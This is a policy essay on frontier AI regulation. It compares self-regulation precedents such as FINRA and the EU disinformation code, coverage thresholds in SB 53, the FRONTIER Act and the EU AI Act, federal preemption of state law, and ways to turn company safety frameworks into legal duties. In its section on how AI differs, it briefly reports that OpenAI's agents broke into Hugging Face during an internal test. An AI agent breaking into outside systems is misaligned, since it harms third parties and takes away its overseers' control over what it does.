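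On 1 July 2025 the code became part of the system created by the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The largest platforms must pay for annual independent audits, which now cover the commitments they have signed. Breaking a commitment isn't an offence in itself, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

This arrangement is a lot like the AI Act and its Code of Practice. It gave companies a reason to promise less, because they knew that auditors would check their promises. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. A legislature that plans to enforce AI companies' own safety frameworks should expect those companies to promise less too, unless the law sets a minimum.

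X was still bound by the Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million for breaking the Act's own transparency rules.

There is little evidence on whether the code reduced disinformation. The company TrustLab made the first common measurement in a 2023 pilot covering three countries. By then the code was five years old, and nobody had earlier figures to compare the results with.

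### Self-regulation as a way to avoid a law

All four industries acted when they feared something worse. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why this can also benefit the public. Citizens who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, and companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that it no longer seems worthwhile.

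Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict safety law would be worth 100 to the public and cost an industry 60. Campaigning for the law would cost the public 30 and always succeed, so the public would gain 70 overall. If the companies voluntarily take precautions worth slightly more than 70 to the public, nobody has a reason to campaign. The companies can choose the cheapest precautions that meet this level, which cost them perhaps 35. They save 25 compared with the law, and the public gains slightly more than it would by campaigning.

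Companies can offer less when a law is less likely. If a campaign has a 50% chance of success, the public expects to gain 50 − 30 = 20 from it, so the companies need to offer only slightly more than 20. If the chance is 30% or less, they don't need to offer anything. This theory would predict fairly modest promises from American AI developers while Congress is deadlocked and the president can veto a bill.

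The same register of toxic emissions provides some evidence for the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut emissions faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which made a campaign for stricter rules a more serious threat.

The public gains only if it can see what the companies are doing. If they promise precautions worth 70 and deliver 20, citizens lose 50 and don't know that they should be campaigning. Responsible Care may have worked like this for several years. The companies must also keep their promise after the campaign ends, because restarting it costs another 30. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withdrawing its pledge to pause, but some people had treated that pledge as a reason to be patient about legislation.

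The bargain may also leave out the people most at risk. American voters might accept a voluntary scheme that protects them fairly well, but a pandemic started with a misused model would also kill people abroad who had no say in the decision.

Setting a date for compulsory review in advance, as the previous section's sample clause does, partly solves the problem. No new campaign is then needed to keep up the threat of a law, and companies gain less from making promises they intend to drop.

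### The constitutional limit on private regulators

The United States lets private bodies help the government regulate but limits how much they can do alone. Critics say FINRA breaks these limits whether the courts classify it as private or as part of the government. If it is private, the private nondelegation doctrine requires the government to supervise its use of public power. If it is part of the government, the Constitution restricts who may appoint its powerful officials, and FINRA appoints its own. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) accuses FINRA of claiming to be private to avoid the duties of a public body.

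The leading case is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, had misused customers' money. It ordered the firm to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. A year later, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA concluded that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, and began a fast procedure to expel it. Expulsion would have shut Alpine out of the industry before the SEC reviewed the case.

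On 22 November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably win on this one point, and left the larger questions open. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole procedure because he thought FINRA was using significant government power with too little supervision throughout.

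On 2 June 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) records that FINRA filed a rule change the same day so that such expulsions would wait for SEC review. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit, holding that FINRA is private and that the SEC has authority over it at every stage. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

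FINRA has mostly won in court, but largely because the SEC oversees it. Other judges are less comfortable with the arrangement. In *Smith v. SEC* (2026), Judge Chad Readler rejected a businessman's challenge because he had raised his constitutional arguments too late, but added that the man "may well have been entitled to a jury trial". AltsWire's *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker Dealer Controllers* notes that this remark is not binding. In October, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reported that a broker penalised by FINRA had asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to its in-house fines. The broker argued that it was "futile" to take his constitutional arguments to the SEC first, which addresses the ground on which the challenge in *Smith* failed.

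In *Smith*, Judge Eric Murphy pointed out that brokers once chose to join an association and accepted its procedures by joining. Since 1983 they have had to join or leave the business, so it is much harder to say that they agreed to give up a jury trial. This is the point in the case that matters most for AI, because Hassabis's plan would also go from voluntary to mandatory. A developer that volunteers for review consents to it, but the review needs a stronger legal basis once the developer can't sell its model in the United States without passing.

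An industry-funded body could test models and publish its findings with fairly little legal risk. If Congress wanted it to do more, the FINRA cases suggest several precautions:

- A federal agency, led by officials whom the president appoints, should approve the body's rules and be able to overturn its decisions.
- The agency should have a chance to review any order that keeps a developer out of the US market before the order takes effect.
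- The government should go to court for large fines, at least where the offence resembles fraud or another traditional legal wrong.
- The agency should have a deadline. The New Civil Liberties Alliance describes a broker who waited four years for the SEC to decide his first appeal, and whose whole case took ten.

Blocking one model is less severe than expelling a brokerage, because the developer can still sell its other models. A court might therefore allow a short delay but not an indefinite one, though this is uncertain because no court has ruled on an AI body of this kind. The safest design would leave the final decision to the agency and use the private body for its technical staff, but a poorly staffed agency could approve whatever the private body recommends.

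The White House has already considered a proposal based on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report that officials were reviewing it, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved.

### How AI differs

Very few companies make frontier models, which ought to make self-regulation easier. They can watch each other closely, and like the nuclear operators, they could all suffer for one company's accident. Bhardwaj describes them as each other's hostages for this reason. But they also compete fiercely, and an agreement among six companies on when to release their products can turn into a cartel. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties companies can impose on one another, so AI developers would probably need a statute or a regulator's supervision before they could punish a rival for releasing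 early.

With so few companies, researchers would also struggle to repeat the chemical study, in which King and Lenox could compare thousands of facilities inside and outside the programme. If every frontier AI company joins a scheme, as the nuclear operators joined INPO, researchers will have no non-members to compare them with.

AI also changes much faster than these institutions did. The brokers took 45 years to go from a voluntary association to a compulsory one, and the European platforms took nearly seven years to get from their first code to audits of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be critically dangerous. Even a three-year voluntary phase would cover several generations of models, and the law might come after the most important decisions had been made.

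The older industries could also measure what they were trying to reduce, such as emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants or emissions from chemical companies. For AI, the Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former chief AI officials from the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model. An AI body could check that a developer had followed every agreed procedure and still not know whether the model was safe.

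An AI testing body's findings could also be dangerous. Unlike FINRA's inspectors, its testers might discover new ways to attack a power grid, and the article warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. It would have to keep secret some of the evidence the public needs to judge its work.

The timing of the harm also differs. A broker harms customers by dealing with them, so FINRA can concentrate on what firms do in the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was involved. In this respect a frontier developer is more like a nuclear operator, whose plant can hurt people before it sells any electricity. INPO's inspectors watch staff run the plant on site, and an AI body would need similar access during training and internal testing.

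## Which models and developers the law should cover, and which government decides

The law needs a rule for which models and developers it covers, including which training sites inspectors should visit. Lawmakers can base this rule on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company that made it, or what the model can do in tests. The EU relies mainly on computing power, while American lawmakers usually combine it with company size. Rules based on test results exist mostly in proposals and voluntary schemes.

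### Training compute

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same threshold as SB 53. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July.

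A developer can tell before training whether a compute threshold will apply to it, and an inspector can check its bills for chips and electricity. But these thresholds don't count computing power used after training, and a model can often do more when it has more time to reason about each answer.

Sources disagree about whether any model has reached California's threshold of 10^26. Brookings says none has, because the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which would exceed the threshold unless the estimate is at least five times too high. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered, which contradicts its claim that no model qualifies, since SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. Epoch's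 figure is the better guide, and the law already applies to models on the market.

### Company size

SB 53 puts some duties on every developer above the compute threshold and heavier ones on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act has two higher tiers, and a developer must meet both financial tests to enter either.

| FRONTIER Act tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
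|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The sums cover three years, so the top tier starts at an average of about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion a year in AI spending.

Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter of the bill, defends the spending test in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He argues that the test focuses on the few companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups. That aim is reasonable, since an annual audit could be a serious expense for a small firm and a trivial one for Google.

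Revenue, however, has very little to do with how dangerous a model is. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when its maker has few customers. Spending is the better measure, since investors may fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything. But a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the bill's lowest tier because it would not meet the revenue test. Congress could fix this by dropping that test for companies that spend that much.

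### Measured capability

Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which models to cover, and Executive Order 14409 uses a classified hacking test. Either method can cover a small, efficient model that is dangerous and exempt a huge one that isn't, but it is only as reliable as its tests.

The FRONTIER Act uses only compute and money to define its tiers. Capability becomes relevant later, when a developer assesses the risks of a model that the bill already covers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the Act as setting obligations according to what a system can do, but the bill's text doesn't support that description.

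The EU comes closer to using capability to decide which models to cover. It can designate a model below its compute threshold if the model poses a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current American state law.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that three developers each sell one model in California and the EU.

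- A used 3 × 10^26 operations and has $12 billion in annual revenue.
- B used 2 × 10^26 operations and has $200 million in annual revenue.
- C used only 5 × 10^25 operations and has $50 billion in annual revenue.

C has better algorithms, and its model matches A's on tests for dangerous abilities, while B's does much worse. The FRONTIER Act also requires figures for AI spending, so suppose that A spent $15 billion over the past 36 months, B $2 billion and C $30 billion.

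| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, plus reports on new models and incidents | Reports on new models and incidents | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier, with continuing outside assessment | Middle tier, with a safety framework and yearly audit | Nothing |
| Capability test, as Hassabis proposes | Review | Nothing | Review |

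Both American compute thresholds exclude C, although its model is as dangerous as A's and C could easily afford to comply. The capability test classifies all three developers correctly, but only because the example assumes that the tests work. EU law covers all three, so B must meet duties designed for a more dangerous model.

California's law and the federal FRONTIER Act treat B differently because only the federal bill counts B's spending. If B had spent $900 million instead of $2 billion, it would drop to the lowest federal tier and have much the same duties as it does in California. A $500 million revenue threshold with no compute test would be a poor substitute because it would catch A and C, but also any supermarket chain of that size that trained a small model to predict demand.

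A law could use each measure for the purpose it suits best. Training compute could determine who has to run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities, using the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The test results could then determine which models need strict precautions, and company size could determine how much reporting and auditing a developer has to pay for. A and C would go on to a full review, while B would file its test results and do little else. More developers would have to test their models, and most of the additional ones would probably find nothing alarming.

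### Who can move the thresholds

Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts let the state's attorney general change the definitions directly. The final version is slower but leaves the decision with elected lawmakers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can veto the change.

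The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would have to give at least 180 days' notice of any change.

The bill's worst mistake on coverage is probably that it gives the Under Secretary no power to lower the threshold. Raising the threshold makes sense when computing gets cheaper, since developers well behind the frontier would otherwise cross 10^26 operations. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The bill tells the Under Secretary to cover the developers who present catastrophic risk and to consider algorithmic efficiency, but the only way to bring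 Developer C under the law would be for Congress to pass another one.

An official with unlimited power to lower the threshold could use it against a company the administration dislikes. Congress could instead create a power like the EU's to designate individual models, and require each designation to come with published reasons based on test results and a right of appeal.

### Staying just below

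Brookings reports a concern that companies will train models using just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations gives up only 1% of the compute, so it would hardly affect what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, so a developer couldn't avoid the federal threshold by stopping there and doing the remaining training as fine-tuning.

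Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, is harder to deal with. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act, in an early text published by the New York State Senate, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't. A company that distilled its own frontier model would still be a frontier developer, but it could apparently release the smaller model without the report the bill requires for frontier models. A rival that distilled the same model might have no obligations under the bill. The drafters evidently knew about the problem, because the bill's emergency orders extend to models trained largely on a blocked model's outputs.

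The money thresholds are harder to exploit. No sensible company would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, though it might move its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act combines the figures of a developer and its affiliates. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly may not count. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might interpret the definition to include direct control, but Congress could fix it by adding "directly or".

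### Open-weight and foreign models

None of these compute thresholds depends on whether a developer publishes its model's weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving outsiders a model to copy or modify counts as deploying it. The bill also lists releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. This is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers.

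Developers cannot meet some duties for a model that anyone can download. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and SB 53 left it out. A law that covers open models needs most of its duties to apply before release.

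The FRONTIER Act is less clear about people who modify somebody else's model. It counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it for a week might therefore be a frontier developer, or it might not, because it didn't do the original training. The Under Secretary has to write rules on which modifications are substantial and could use them to exempt light ones, but the bill itself should settle who counts as the developer.

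The bill applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company that sells to Americans. Making that company obey would be harder, particularly if it has no American assets and posts its weights online for free. An emergency order would bind anyone other than the developer only if they knew of the order and acted together with the developer. An American business that ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers could probably keep doing so.

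A foreign developer that wants American customers, cloud services or investors has more to lose by ignoring the law than one that wants none of these. Covering the second kind of developer may achieve little beyond a public record that it ignored the law. American makers of open models would then bear costs that some of their foreign competitors escape, though the same is true of many product safety laws.

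### One national rule or stricter state laws

For now, states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier developers. California and New York require these developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Congress can preempt these laws, and companies have lobbied it to do so.

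The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt state laws until Congress repealed it, with no three-year limit. The three-year limit appeared in an earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into smaller bills, and the FRONTIER Act took over the safety rules. In December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, still attributed a three-year clause to the FRONTIER Act and attacked it, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

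The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. They could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive, since it covers none of the preempted subjects.

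Disagreement over whether the bill blocks existing state laws or only new ones could cause years of litigation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the clause stops states from passing new laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says it is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, which supports the sponsors' reading, but a court would have to follow the text rather than the summary.

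The FRONTIER Act puts duties only on developers above 10^26, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model. If California lowered its own threshold to 10^25 to cover developer C, the federal law would apparently block the change. C would then have no federal or state duties on catastrophic risk, but would still have to obey the European ones. If Congress wants to displace state rules, it could at least do so only for developers that the federal law covers.

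### Weighing the two sides

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state definitions and duties burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption.

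Those figures cover state AI laws in general, so they are very weak evidence about frontier safety laws. Frontier laws exempt small businesses and, by Brookings' count, reach perhaps five to eight companies, which have the resources to deal with three statutes. These companies can often comply with all three by following the strictest rule. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so a report that meets New York's deadline also meets California's.

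A better argument for a national rule is that most large AI companies operate in California, so the state's law effectively sets the standard for everyone, including Americans who can't vote for its legislators. Even Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

On the other side, Congress has had years to act and hasn't. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The states' record so far is fairly moderate. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. Fiefia's Utah bill, which used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, failed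 in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

Which government decides should depend on what the law requires. A company can publish several safety documents, or one that satisfies every state, without much delay. But if three states each required approval before release and ran 30-day reviews one after another, a model would wait 90 days, and one refusal could in practice stop a national launch. The case for a single authority is therefore much stronger for compulsory approval than for the disclosure laws that states have now.

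### A federal floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could keep or pass laws that protect people more. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

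A federal floor would let states pass stronger laws, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger. A company with a frontier model, $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework under California's law but not under the FRONTIER Act. But the federal bill would give it only 72 hours to report most serious incidents, much less time than California does. Neither law is stronger on every point, so they would have to be compared duty by duty. Congress should write that into the text, or companies will argue that one weak clause in a state law is enough to preempt all of it.

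Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies something close to a national standard while leaving states free to respond to new dangers.

The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports Butler's argument that a president can't cancel state laws this way. An order can direct lawsuits and attach conditions to some funds, but a state law stays in force until a court or a federal statute displaces it. Congress has shown little support for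 a blanket ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

### Anthropic's position in June and October

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft bill it circulated in October would override certain state laws, including some in California, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

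The two positions are consistent if the October draft is a strong federal law. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation, which is more than SB 53 requires. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic was therefore proposing to displace state laws with a federal law weaker than a bill already before the House.

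Anthropic may have judged that only a modest bill could pass, and a modest law in force would protect people better than an ambitious bill that Trump vetoed. But the states would give up their powers at once, while the benefits would depend on a federal administration that has so far preferred voluntary rules. If that administration enforced the law poorly, California could no longer step in. If the federal law instead set a minimum that states could exceed, Anthropic could support a modest bill without asking any state to repeal a stronger law.

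## Turning a company's safety framework into a legal duty

Once a legislature has decided which developers to cover, it must specify what they have to do. Most legislatures have started from the safety frameworks that developers already publish, because a company can't easily argue that its own policy is unworkable. But wording that reads well in a company policy may have little effect in a statute.

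### One promise, four possible laws

Suppose a company's framework promises, "We test our most capable models for biological risk before wide release." A legislature could turn this promise into law in at least four ways.

- **A duty to publish:** "A developer shall publish a description of how it tests its frontier models for biological risk."
- **A duty to follow:** "A developer shall publish such a description and comply with it."
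- **A state minimum:** "Before giving more than 1,000 people outside the company access to a frontier model, under any name, a developer shall test how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. It shall run the test with the model's safeguards switched off, and biologists whom it does not employ shall spend at least 200 hours on it."
- **A duty to pass:** "No developer shall give more than 1,000 people outside the company access to a frontier model, under any name, until the agency has found that the model, with its safeguards on, gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon."

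The company then tests one model only by asking it multiple-choice questions for an afternoon. It doesn't test another model at all, but sells 300,000 subscribers access to it as a "preview" and argues that a preview isn't a wide release.

| | Does the weak test break the law? | Does the untested preview break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | No, if the description is accurate | No, if the description is accurate |
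| Duty to follow | No, because the promise doesn't say how good the test must be | Unclear, because a court would have to decide what "wide" means |
| State minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to pass | The company can't release the model on the strength of it | Yes |

Under the duty to follow, a court has to apply words that the company chose, including "test", "most capable" and "wide". The state minimum removes the advantage the company gets from choosing the words. But a company could still run all 200 hours of testing, learn that its model would help a novice make anthrax, and legally release it the next day, which only the duty to pass prevents.

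Whether a law closes the preview loophole depends little on how strict it is. The state minimum closes it by specifying a number of users and including the words "under any name", while a duty to pass before "wide release" would leave it open. The drawback of using numbers is that two hundred hours may be far too many for one model and too few for another, and somebody at the agency has to keep the figure up to date.

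### When companies write the rules and the state enforces them

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a version of this idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), an article about corporate crime. Each company writes rules for its own operations and sends them to a government agency, which approves them or returns them as too weak. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. The company also sets up a compliance group, which must tell the agency if managers overrule it. Government inspectors mostly check that this group is doing its job.

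Braithwaite thought that rules written this way would fit each company better and change faster than a general code. But he also expected that agencies would need a lot of staff to approve so many sets of rules, that companies would word theirs to make evasion easy, and that nobody could fully guarantee the independence of a compliance group that the company pays.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined a related approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government using this approach to make food safe requires each factory to work out where contamination could happen, plan how to prevent it and keep records that inspectors can check. The alternatives are to tell every factory which equipment to use or to limit bacteria in the finished product. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation makes most sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule and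 the regulator can't easily measure the result. The regulator must also be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, because a company may gain by planning badly.

Frontier AI fits part of this description very well. Nobody can measure the catastrophes that a safety framework prevented, and testing methods change every few months. But the companies are fairly similar and their frameworks already share many elements, so common rules should be easier to write for them than for thousands of food factories. Braithwaite's worry about staff also matters less when a law covers five to eight companies. An agency could read every framework in a few weeks if it could hire people who understood them.

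### SB 53, clause by clause

California's SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles are based on "trust but verify". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties in three sections of the state's Business and Professions Code.

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects |
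| 22757.12(b) | It must review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
| 22757.12(c) | Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and a large one must summarise its risk assessments and their results |
| 22757.12(d) | A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
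| 22757.12(e) | Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| 22757.13 | Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 22757.15 | A large developer that breaks these rules or its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue |

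The ten subjects include danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, internal use and the security of model weights. The list determines what a company must write about but does not set a minimum standard for any subject. For example, a developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could apparently write that it uses none. SB 53 therefore requires a developer to follow the standards it sets for itself.

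The hypothetical company's weak test would probably be legal under SB 53. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so the company's preview would count and it would have to publish a transparency report. The lack of biological test results in that report would be embarrassing but not necessarily illegal. The law also makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company could hardly claim this exception for 300,000 paying subscribers, but it might for a preview limited to 200 selected partners.

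Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, which applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if they don't. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract.

Brookings values the law's continuing oversight, because yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports keep officials informed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is much more critical, and says the law secures only "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way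 to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The critics' argument is stronger. Information helps officials only if they can tell whether it is true, and SB 53 includes neither the approval of company rules nor the routine inspection that Braithwaite considered essential. Its protections for employees who report violations partly make up for the lack of routine inspection.

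### What SB 1047 would have done

The California legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. It would also have required a yearly outside audit, according to the legislative database LegiPlex, and, according to Stanford, prohibited the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

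Under SB 1047, a first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. If that computing power had cost $300 million, the limits would have been $30 million and $90 million. SB 53 limits fines for the same company to $1 million per violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. SB 53's sponsors then narrowed that bill as it moved through the legislature. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that they removed independent audits planned for 2030, lowered the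 maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

After the accidents of 2026, the duties SB 1047 would have imposed before training look less excessive than they did in 2024. The bill's central standard would still have been hard to apply, because a judge would have had to decide how much risk of catastrophe is "unreasonable" when developers disagreed about how to measure that risk. A company would have learned the answer only after releasing its model.

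### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment of March 2026 removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, the amended Act requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, although New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the Act takes effect in January 2027.

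AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS found four measures that recur in American and international texts. The first is a safety framework that the developer must carry out and regularly update. Lawmakers evidently agree on starting with a framework, but disagree about how much of its content the state should write.

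The EU writes more of it. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk. Article 55 then imposes four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
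- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The law sets this minimum, though in loose terms. Testing a model for an afternoon with multiple-choice questions would almost certainly fall short of the state of the art. The duties would also cover the preview, because they apply to a model on the EU market whatever the company calls it.

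The Code of Practice supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. Its safety and security chapter requires a company to write a framework with risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and must send the office a report on the model, normally before release. Under Article 55, companies that don't sign the Code must show that they have other adequate ways of complying, which the Commission assesses.

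The EU's approach comes closer to Braithwaite's design than SB 53 does, because a public body receives each company's rules and can question them. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve a framework before the company uses it, and the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

| | Closest of the four duties | Weak biological test | Untested paid preview | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
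| SB 53 | Follow | Probably legal | Transparency report required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Follow | Probably legal | Depends on the company's framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 1047, vetoed | State minimum | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| EU AI Act | State minimum | Illegal | Illegal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

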